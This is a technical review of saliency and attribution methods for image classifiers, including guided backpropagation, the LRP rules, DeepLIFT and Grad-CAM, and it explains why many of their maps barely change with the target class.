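For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random, computed a map for each class and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. They drew new classes for every picture, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual pair, as it could in the later experiment in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. In the trained VGG-16, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation. ResNet-50, whose skip connections let signals bypass layers, gave similar maps with an added grid pattern.

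They also changed the network's prediction without visibly changing the picture. They changed the pixel values of a panda photograph slightly, in the direction that most increased the classification error, and VGG-16 then labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, but the gradient map changed considerably.

Guided backpropagation clearly fails here, because a user who wanted to know why the network predicted "hat" would get a neat drawing of a panda. The change in the gradient map is harder to interpret, because the alteration also flipped some of the ReLU masks, and in the stability test by Li and colleagues, gradient maps changed more than those of any other method even when the class was fixed. A random alteration of the same size that left the prediction at "panda" would have served as a control.

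People still use guided backpropagation to explain networks' outputs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to measure how relevant each part of a recording is to a chosen logit. Nie and colleagues write the derivation above for one-dimensional inputs, so a convolutional network for such recordings could also produce a map that mostly retraces the recorded curve. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists the misleading structure of modified gradients among the standing criticisms of saliency methods. It adds that such flaws matter more now that researchers use these methods to correct models as well as to inspect them.

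### Does the plain gradient depend on the class?

The two papers disagree about the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient map also barely changed with the selected neuron, and concluded that choosing a class does not control which object the map marks. Nie and colleagues found that the map changed greatly from class to class. They cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as having observed this earlier, although that paper concludes the opposite. Rebuffi and colleagues, who include Vedaldi, later described Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 result as showing that the gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are all insensitive to the class.

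Both observations can be correct if the gradients for two classes are large in the same places but have different values there. There is reason to expect this, because every gradient map at the input is a sum of first-layer filters, placed wherever the photograph activated them. The masks determine which filters are included and are the same for all classes, so the class changes only each filter's weight and sign. A viewer therefore sees specks over the same object in both maps, even though the specks don't match in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

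An extreme case shows how much the result then depends on the form of the maps. Suppose the gradients for two classes cover the same object, and every value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The distances below assume each map is scaled to length 1.

| What one compares | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Values with their signs | 0 | 1.41 |
| Absolute values | 0.64 | 0.85 |
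| Largest absolute value of three independent colour channels | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Absolute values averaged over blocks of 5 × 5 pixels | 0.98 | 0.21 |

The same two gradients look unrelated in the first row and almost identical in the last. Simonyan and colleagues display the gradient as in the third row, and viewing a heatmap from a distance has roughly the same effect as the averaging in the fourth. The figures will differ in a real network, where the values are not pure noise and the colour channels of one pixel are not independent.

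The published measurements fall between the two readings. In the test by Li and colleagues, the gradient maps for two classes were far less alike than the guided backpropagation maps, but still clearly correlated. Sixt and colleagues report structural similarities between 0.4 and 0.8 for the group of methods that includes the gradient. Only the signed sums in the test by Rebuffi and colleagues fell below zero.

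Noise explains part of the large distance that Nie and colleagues measured for the gradient. They also found a much larger distance for the gradient than for the other two methods in a VGG-16 with random weights. This network had learned nothing about any class, so the distance cannot have come from evidence for the classes. Each logit had its own random weights, and therefore its own noise. The trained network's gradient may also contain real evidence, but we can't tell it from noise by the distance alone.

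SmoothGrad removes some of this noise, which makes the underlying signal easier to see. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* reports that, in a picture of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, SmoothGrad depended more on the class than guided backpropagation did, but SmoothGrad's map for the cat still marked both animals. This is only one picture, but the result is consistent with the gradient containing some class information as well as a response to the foreground that the classes share.

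Scaling helps to hide differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted each picture for print using its own extreme values, then applied a function that appears to be the sigmoid, which compresses large values. If one class had a much weaker gradient than another, their pictures would still look equally strong. This especially matters for the random mixture of neurons, whose gradient is the same mixture of the individual neurons' gradients. Many class-specific contributions cancel and the remainder may be faint, but the adjustment makes it as visible as the map of a single class. Nie and colleagues also scaled their maps, so that none had a length above 1. The distances between their maps therefore mostly reflect differences in pattern, including fine specks that a viewer ignores.

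Depth probably contributes to the similarity between maps, but it can't explain why the two papers disagree, since both groups traced the signal from the class logits to the pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the choice of neuron mattered least when they started from the deepest layers. Two logits share every layer below the last one, while two neurons further down share fewer. Features near the input also distinguish least between classes, so a pixel-level map is a poor place to look for a visible difference. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi swapped neurons in AlexNet, while Nie and colleagues changed classes in the deeper VGG-16, and neither group ran the other's comparison on its own network.

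One can test these explanations on a given network by subtracting the similarity of gradient maps between classes from their similarity within a class, first for the signed maps and then for absolute values averaged over small blocks. If the signed maps differ between classes but this gap is near zero, the difference is probably noise. If the gap is clearly positive for the signed maps but not for the averaged ones, the gradient depends on the class in a way that the usual heatmap does not show. In that case, subtracting one class's gradient from the other's may not make the heatmap more useful, because the difference can be large over the same object as both original maps.

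## Why relevance rules that keep only positive contributions give every class the same map

Excitation backpropagation failed the test by Rebuffi and colleagues as clearly as guided backpropagation did, but for a different reason. It belongs to a family of relevance methods that give a share of the class score only to units that contributed positively to a sum. In these methods, each layer averages the signal from the layer above, so after enough layers the signals for two classes differ little.

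### One rule under three names

The basic LRP rule gives each lower unit a share in proportion to its contribution $a_i w_{ik}$, which can be negative. The z-plus rule drops the negative contributions before it divides:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+}\, R_k$$

The superscript + keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which derives this rule from local approximations of the network's units. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that excitation backpropagation uses the same rule, and that the rule is a special case of LRP's alpha-beta rule. The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately, then multiplies the positive shares by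 $\alpha$ and the negative shares by $-\beta$. Relevance is conserved if $\alpha - \beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive part remains.

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 received the contributions 4, 1 and −1 from three units below it. The rules then pass on the following amounts:

| Rule | Unit that contributed 4 | Unit that contributed 1 | Unit that contributed −1 |
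|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Z-plus ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A practical reason to drop the negative part was stability. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet, but z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The basic rule divides by a sum in which positive and negative contributions can almost cancel, so a tiny change in the picture can greatly change the shares. The z-plus denominator has no such cancellation. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, added very faint noise to 40 photographs and recomputed a VGG-16's maps. The maps typically changed by 1.5% with the basic rule and 0.06% with z-plus.

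### What repeated averaging does to two classes

Let $Z_l^+$ be the matrix of all the shares in layer $l$, with one column for each upper unit and one row for each lower unit. The map for class $c$ is then

$$R^c = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_L^+\, e_c\, S_c$$

As in the formula for the gradient, the class appears only at the far right of the product, in the one-hot vector $e_c$ and the logit $S_c$. The matrices depend on the photograph but not on the class. Unlike the gradient's matrices, they contain no negative numbers, and each column sums to one unless a bias term absorbs some of the relevance.

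A two-unit network with the same matrix in every layer shows the consequence. Let the evidence for "cat" enter at the first unit, as $(1, 0)$, and the evidence for "dog" at the second, as $(0, 1)$. The table follows both through three layers, first with a matrix of positive shares and then with a rotation, which has a negative entry:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

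| Layers passed | "Cat" with $Z$ | "Dog" with $Z$ | Cosine similarity | "Cat" with $Q$ | "Dog" with $Q$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 | (0.28, 0.96) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 | (−0.352, 0.936) | (−0.936, −0.352) | 0 |

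The first matrix shrinks the difference to a fifth of its size at each layer, so after three layers 0.008 of the original difference remains. The rotation keeps the two vectors at right angles through any number of layers.

The factor of one fifth comes from the overlap between the columns of $Z$, which is the sum of the smaller entry in each row, $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. By a standard result on Markov chains, if each column consists of shares that add up to one and every pair of columns overlaps by at least $o$, at most $1 - o$ of the difference between two inputs survives, which here is one fifth. *Playing the Network Backward* describes excitation backpropagation as a Markov chain, a random walk from a logit down to the pixels in which each step depends only on the current position. If the walk is long enough and the routes mix, the pixel where it ends hardly depends on the logit where it started.

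### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Take an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

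The bracket is a single number, so every $v$ yields the same pattern $c$, only stronger, weaker or with its sign reversed.

The proof can be pictured as a shrinking cone. Since no entry is negative, the columns of the first matrix, drawn as arrows from the origin, all lie in the same quadrant, and their positive combinations fill a cone. The columns of the next product are such combinations, so they stay inside the cone. The proof shows that the widest angle between any two columns never grows and, under the stated conditions, can converge only to zero. The condition about right angles is necessary because two non-negative columns at right angles have no nonzero entries in the same position, so nothing mixes them.

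This explains why, in the test of *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, the two Deep Taylor maps of a picture differed noticeably only when one class had a negative logit. If the product is close to rank 1, the class can otherwise change only the factor $S_c$.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence, and a real network has a finite number of layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to rounding error. However, the simulation treated each convolution as if it covered a single position. In a real convolutional layer, units at distant positions receive input from different parts of the picture, so their columns do not overlap and the theorem does not apply to them. Columns therefore converge first at each position, and convergence spreads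 across the picture only as far as neighbouring filters overlap. Fully connected layers do not have this limit, and VGG-16 has three of them at the top, where the choice of class enters the calculation.

### Measurements on real networks

Sixt and colleagues computed maps for 200 ImageNet validation images, once for the correct class and once for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one example, they scaled the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to between 0 and 1 and subtracted one from the other. The difference had an L1 norm of 0.000371.

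Two similar maps do not show where in the network the difference disappeared, so they also introduced cosine similarity convergence. This measure replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagates each back through the network for the same image, and records their cosine similarity at every layer. If the matrix product has rank 1, both vectors must end up on the same line. They used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, which gave 1,000 paths.

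All the methods tracked this way, except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Z-plus was among the fastest to do so, and its median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. This is possible because a negative entry does not by itself preserve a difference. For example, the matrix

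$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.5 \\ -0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

removes 30% of the difference between any two inputs with the same total. With $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$, the rule converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps became noisier.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution converged for a different reason. Both methods estimate directions from the training data and use them to separate the signal in a layer's activations from noise. In VGG-16, these directions mostly point the same way. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, and their measurements used only one set of these directions.

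Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps for the two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs, again with VGG-16. They also measured faithfulness on 200 photographs by blurring patches in decreasing and then in increasing order of importance. A larger gap between the curves for the two orders means a more faithful map. The last column gives the share of the map's total absolute value that lies on the animal, measured on 200 photographs of pets.

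| Rule | Spearman correlation between classes | Faithfulness | Share on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.76 | 0.053 | 73.6% |
| Z-plus | 1.00 | 0.431 | 81.6% |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 1.00 | 0.431 | 85.5% |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 57.7% |

The two z-plus maps have a correlation of 1.00. Shared evidence can't explain this, because Sixt and colleagues found nearly the same result with random classes. The correlations are computed from absolute values, which ignore sign, so the basic rule's two maps may differ more than their correlation of 0.76 suggests. Ignoring sign removes no information from the z-plus maps, because all their values have the same sign.

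The table also shows that a map can do well on a faithfulness test and still be the same for another class. Blurring a dog lowers the score of whichever breed the network predicted, so a map that covers the dog does well without showing why the network chose that breed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared methods by hiding parts of the picture behind a blurred copy. Several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but so did guided backpropagation. Such a test can help choose a method for finding the parts of a picture that activate the network, but it does not vary the target class.

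Gibaru and Nyiri also used z-plus to measure how much each part of an animal contributes. In their 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. Since the runner-up class ranks the pixels in almost the same order, this difference probably reflects what VGG-16 responds to in a picture of an animal, not what separates one breed from another.

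### DeepLIFT and the effect of removing one step

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for a photograph with those for a reference picture, such as a black or blurred one, and traces the difference in the class score back to the pixels. Like the alpha-beta rule, it keeps positive and negative contributions apart. But it lets one turn into the other on the way down. For the positive relevance, the step through a layer is

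$$R_l^{+} = D\,\big(W_{+}^\top R_{l+1}^{+} + W_{-}^\top R_{l+1}^{-}\big)$$

Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the layer's positive and negative weights, and $D$ keeps only units whose activation is higher than it is for the reference image. The product of a negative weight and negative relevance is positive, so evidence against one feature can become evidence for another. A matching formula gives the negative relevance.

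Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange and let positive relevance pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. Under their theory, both streams should then converge, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative ones. After the change, DeepLIFT converged about as fast as z-plus. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ only in the step that should decide whether it converges. The result shows that the choice of class can affect DeepLIFT's maps, but not that the maps are faithful.

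### Using different rules in different layers

LRP's developers had noticed the problem before Sixt and colleagues explained it. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, acknowledge that the alpha-beta rule, applied to every layer, gives relevance to similar features whichever class one chooses. Their remedy is a composite of several rules:

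- The fully connected layers near the output use the basic rule or its ε version, which keep the negative contributions.
- The convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2, which avoids the noise that the basic rule produces in deep networks.
- The layer next to the pixels, and sometimes several layers above it, use a "flat" rule that spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs.

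Their example is a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With VGG-16, the basic rule, the alpha-beta rule, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution marked much the same areas for both animals. The composite maps separated them, with warm colours on the requested animal and cold colours on evidence against it. When the flat rule covered all the convolutional layers, the maps lost their detail and became coarse, like those of CAM.

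Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside the bounding box of the labelled object, and reported that the composites improved localisation and class sensitivity. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. The Pascal VOC result is more relevant to class sensitivity because some of its pictures contain several classes, each scored separately, while each ImageNet picture has one labelled class.

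Other researchers combine the rules differently. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests the ε rule in either the last three layers or all fully connected layers, with z-plus in the rest. Binder and colleagues use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the γ rule in the convolutional ones. The γ rule keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones. Binder and colleagues lower this weight from 1.0 to 0.01 over the convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey state that such combinations have proved more faithful than any single rule.

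**The answer for VGG-16.** Sixt and colleagues tested composites with $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$. In VGG-16, random relevance vectors no longer converged in the fully connected layers, but they began to converge as soon as they reached the convolutional layers. The class could therefore make a region of the map stronger or weaker, but it could not bring out different details within the region. As an approximation, the value at pixel $i$ is

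$$R_i^c \approx s_c(\text{region of } i)\; p_i$$

where $s_c$ varies slowly across the picture and depends on the class, while the fine pattern $p$ is the same for all classes. Guided Grad-CAM has this structure by design. A composite map for "tiger cat" may thus correctly point to the cat instead of the dog. But if it shows the stripes more clearly than the ears, that may have nothing to do with the class. To check this, one can compare the maps for two classes within small windows after scaling each window to the same strength. If they still match there, the detail comes from $p$.

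ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so the composite keeps negative contributions in a single step. Below that layer, average pooling sends the same gradient to every position, and the last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid. A few 3 × 3 filters connect most of that grid, so the convergence is no longer local. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. They measured alpha-beta composites, so their results don't show how much the γ rule would help.

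Binder and colleagues argue that if a network's lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing computed from those layers can depend on it, so a faithful map must leave it blank. Their argument is about networks with random weights in the upper layers, but it applies equally to maps for two classes, since both logits use the same lower layers. Maps for different classes should therefore agree on many irrelevant pixels, but this does not justify cat and dog maps that also agree on the relevant ones.

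Sixt and colleagues concede that some applications may not need class sensitivity. They cite a study that used z-plus to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The disease affects the whole brain, so local, low-level features are enough to predict it, and a scan contains no second object with competing evidence. But the map still can't show a doctor which areas count against the diagnosis, because all its values have the same sign.

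### LRP research in 2025 and 2026

Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the classical relevance rules all solve the same optimisation problem and differ only in which contributions they take as a reference. They use this result to derive new rules, including one that gives more relevance to the positive contributions of strongly active units. On VGG-16, the maps for the two highest-scoring classes had a correlation of 1.00 under each new rule they tested, as they did under z-plus. They attribute this to the class entering only through the output layer. But the class also enters only there under the basic rule, which gave a correlation of just 0.76, so the averaging below the output layer must matter as well.

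*Playing the Network Backward*, which comes partly from the Berlin institutes where LRP originated, examines both the routes that relevance takes through the network and the final map. When the researchers replaced learned weights with random ones, the routes changed greatly, but some maps kept much of their structure. They accept that this is a failure of the maps and conclude that the information is lost in the step from routes to pixels. A random walk that mixes would produce the same result, since two walks can take different routes near the output and still end at the same pixels. The experiment compares networks rather than target classes, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

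*Hidden Monotonicity* comes closer to DeepLIFT's solution. It splits a network into two streams that contain only non-negative weights and whose difference equals the original output. Negative weights become links between the streams. Each stream multiplies non-negative matrices, and its gradients grow very large in deep networks, so the method subtracts an offset at every layer. A setting determines how close the result is to the original gradient. By the theorem's logic, class information should survive mainly in the differences between the streams, and the offsets make these differences easier to see.

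The paper's comparison on VGG-16 cannot confirm this, because it measures only faithfulness, localisation and robustness. On one localisation measure, guided backpropagation, which returns nearly the same map for every class, scored higher (0.632) than the LRP version of the method, which is designed to use negative evidence (0.588). A random map scored 0.425.

A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "LRP" on a figure whether the map depends on the class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers who apply LRP to tissue images report the propagation rules and their parameters. For a composite, this means reporting the rule for each group of layers. The class-sensitivity test has to use exactly that combination on the same network, because a composite that separates two classes in VGG-16 may fail to do so in ResNet-50.

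## When Grad-CAM and attention maps separate classes

The relevance rules in the previous section lose the difference between two classes as they pass relevance back through many layers to the pixels. Grad-CAM skips most of those layers by stopping at the last convolutional layer, where features distinguish best between classes. It also keeps the negative weights that the z-plus rule drops. In the tests described earlier, its maps for the most and least likely classes were unrelated or even opposite, but it is much worse at separating the most likely class from the runner-up.

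### How one channel separates a dog from a cat

For each feature map, or channel, of the chosen layer, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the target class's logit with respect to that map over all positions. It sums the feature maps using these averages as weights, then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result. The feature maps come from the forward pass and are the same for every class, so changing the class changes only the weights.

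Suppose the layer has one position on a cat and one on a dog. A fur channel responds equally to both animals and has a weight of 3 for both classes. A muzzle channel responds only to the dog and has a weight of +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat".

| | Cat region | Dog region |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the fur channel | 1 | 1 |
| Activation of the muzzle channel | 0 | 1 |
| Map for "dog" (3 × fur + 1 × muzzle) | 3 | 4 |
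| Map for "cat" (3 × fur − 1 × muzzle) | 3 | 2 |

Each map is strongest on the animal that matches its class. Without the muzzle channel, both maps would be $(3, 3)$. The muzzle channel separates the classes because its activation differs between the regions and its weight differs between the classes. Both differences are necessary. If the channel responded equally to both animals, the maps would be $(4, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$, which look the same once software rescales them.

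Even with the muzzle channel, a reader may miss the difference between the dog and cat maps. If the software divides each map by its maximum, the dog map becomes $(0.75, 1)$ and the cat map $(1, 0.67)$, so both animals are bright in both heatmaps. Subtracting the unscaled cat map from the unscaled dog map gives $(0, 2)$, because the fur contributes equally to both and cancels. ContrastiveCAM, the method in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, uses differences of this kind.

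Averaging the derivatives loses nothing in a network such as ResNet-50, which reduces each of its last feature maps to its average and computes the logits from these averages:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative of the logit $S_c$ is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position of channel $k$, where $w_k^c$ is the linear layer's weight and $Z$ is the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives to get the channel's weight, which is therefore also $w_k^c / Z$. As Selvaraju and colleagues note, these are the weights used by CAM, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, up to the factor $1/Z$. Before the final ReLU, the map's values sum to the logit minus its bias $b_c$.

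### Why the choice of layer matters

At earlier layers, the derivatives differ from one position to the next. In VGG-16 they also differ at the last convolutional layer, because the fully connected layers above it have separate weights for each position. When the derivatives differ, averaging them over positions discards information about the class.

Suppose a single channel has activation 1 on both the cat and the dog. The derivative of the "dog" logit is 0 on the cat and 2 on the dog, and the derivative of the "cat" logit is 2 on the cat and 0 on the dog. Grad-CAM averages each derivative over the two positions and gets 1, so its map is $(1, 1)$ for either class. Multiplying the derivative by the activation at each position, without averaging, gives $(0, 2)$ for "dog" and $(2, 0)$ for "cat".

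Rebuffi and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM fails before the last convolutional layer because it applies the same channel weights at every position, whatever the picture shows there. Any difference between the regions must therefore come from the feature maps, and feature maps closer to the input often respond to dogs and cats alike.

The pointing game measures how often the strongest point of a class's map lands on an object of that class. On PASCAL VOC with a ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, but at most layers it did worse than always pointing at the image centre, which scores 69.6%. Gradient times activation, which skips Grad-CAM's spatial averaging of the gradients, scored 90.2% at its best layer.

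A map can be class-selective even if the feature maps are not, so Rebuffi and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say it cannot. For example, two channels that both respond to cats and dogs, but in different proportions, can separate the animals if their weights have opposite signs. But the pointing results suggest that averaged derivatives rarely provide such weights at earlier layers.

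Averaging the derivatives can also make Grad-CAM highlight positions that the network did not use, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies derivative and activation position by position, as in the second calculation above. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM's regions were often larger and smoother than HiResCAM's. A blob that covers both animals on a VGG network may therefore come from the averaging and not from evidence that the two classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues tried taking the maximum of the derivatives instead of their average, but Grad-CAM then located objects less well.

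### The two most likely classes

*CASE* tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on a harder pair of classes. Its test compares the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50% ($p < 0.05$).

The four relatives differ from Grad-CAM mainly in how they weight the feature maps:

- Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive derivatives.
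- LayerCAM also uses only positive derivatives, but multiplies each by the activation at its own position.
- Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and measures how far the class score falls.
- Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the photograph and measures the class score of the result.

The table gives the $p$-values for networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-Large (a more recent convolutional network) and DenseNet-201, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The last column repeats the DenseNet test at the final normalization layer, just before the classifier.

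| Method | ResNet | VGG | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed at only one of the two DenseNet layers. Its $p$-value was 1 on ResNet and VGG, which in a one-sided test is strong evidence for the opposite direction, so the median overlap on those networks was almost certainly above 50%. The $p$-value of 0.87 for ConvNeXt is inconclusive. The paper's proposed contrastive method passed in all five columns.

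Williamson and his co-authors retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and every method passed each time, so the result does not depend on a single training run. *CASE* attributes the result to sparse activation. On average, fewer than 20 channels per class were active in DenseNet's last convolution, compared with several hundred in the other networks and around 1,050 in DenseNet's normalization layer.

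These counts are misleading because the layers have very different sizes. In a standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution produces only 32 channels, which the network adds to those from earlier layers, and the classifier uses all 1,920. Fewer than 20 out of 32 may well be about the same proportion as 1,050 out of 1,920. A simpler explanation for Grad-CAM's pass at the last convolution is that the map there covers only a sixtieth of the channels behind the score, and a mixture of so few feature maps changes more easily when the weights change. Grad-CAM failed at the normalization layer, where the map covers all the channels, so its only pass is weak evidence of class sensitivity.

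The failures are also less damaging than they look, because some overlap between the maps for the top class and the runner-up is correct. Each photograph has a single label, and the network had classified all of them correctly, so the runner-up is often another name for the same object, such as a similar species of bird. The published $p$-values pool these pairs with pairs of unrelated classes.

A second experiment in the paper fits this reading. Masking the 5% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered ResNet's confidence by 0.136 on average. Masking the contrastive method's top 5% lowered it by 0.141, and the difference was not statistically significant. Grad-CAM found pixels that mattered to the prediction, even though it marked many of the same pixels for the runner-up class.

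Williamson, Ji and Dwyer call the 50% threshold lenient and do not derive it. On a 7 × 7 grid, the test mostly measures whether the two maps peak in the same cell. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the photograph, and the top 5% of the enlarged map is about two and a half cells. If this area is a round spot, it has a radius of 28 pixels. Two such spots overlap by 50% when their centres are 23 pixels apart, and by 32% when the peak moves to the neighbouring cell. A method can therefore pass by moving its peak one cell along the same bird, and it can fail if the peak stays in place while the rest of the map changes.

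Score-CAM passed on three of the four networks, but *CASE* reports that Score-CAM's maps were often either visually identical or absent. A method can pass with such maps without ever locating separate evidence for two classes. For example, if one of the two maps is blank for 60% of the photographs, with an overlap of zero, and the two maps are identical for the other 40%, the median overlap is zero and the method passes.

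The images in this test show that Grad-CAM's maps are a poor guide to why a network assigned one label rather than another to the same object. The images rarely show whether Grad-CAM can distinguish a dog from a cat beside it.

### Keeping only positive gradients

In the example of the fur and muzzle channels, the negative weight for "cat" made the cat map weaker on the dog. Some methods discard that sign before they add up the channels. Grad-CAM++ replaces each channel's weight with

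$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^k \, \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}^k$ is a coefficient for each position. Leaving that coefficient aside, the example changes as follows, with the value for the cat region first:

| Treatment of the weight −1 | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it, as in Grad-CAM | (3, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Set it to zero, as in Grad-CAM++ | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
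| Take its absolute value | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

Taking absolute values makes evidence against "cat" look exactly like evidence for it, so the two maps become identical. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested this on a VGG-16 by adding the absolute value to Grad-CAM and changing nothing else. They also tested FullGrad, which takes the absolute values of contributions from the input and from every layer's bias terms before adding them up.

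One test compared the maps for the most and least likely classes by the rank correlation of their edge patterns. Another used two versions of the pointing game on photographs containing objects of several classes. The ordinary version uses a separate map for each class, while the restricted version uses the top class's map for every object. A class-sensitive method should score much lower in the restricted version, because one map cannot point to two objects.

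| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game, own map (%) | Pointing game, top class's map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |

Grad-CAM lost 25 points in the restricted game, so its maps for different classes highlighted different objects. With absolute values, it lost only 2. This is strong evidence that discarding the sign causes the failure, because nothing else changed. The 25-point loss also supports the more favourable reading of the results in *CASE*, that Grad-CAM separates different objects better than different labels for one object.

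At earlier layers, the version with absolute values produced sharp silhouettes of everything in the picture, and the correlation between classes rose to between 0.94 and 0.99. Khakzar and colleagues warn against treating these pictures as high-resolution saliency maps. For Grad-CAM++, the correlation fell to 0.23 at the fourth of VGG-16's five blocks, so the maps changed with the class, but they didn't follow the objects. They scored only 36.3% in the ordinary pointing game and 37.1% in the restricted one.

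Earlier work had shown signs of this trade-off. Selvaraju and colleagues tried computing Grad-CAM's weights with guided backpropagation, which passes on only positive signals. The resulting maps located objects slightly better on ImageNet but separated the classes less well. Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, NormGrad, is less class-selective than others because it measures the size of each contribution and ignores its sign.

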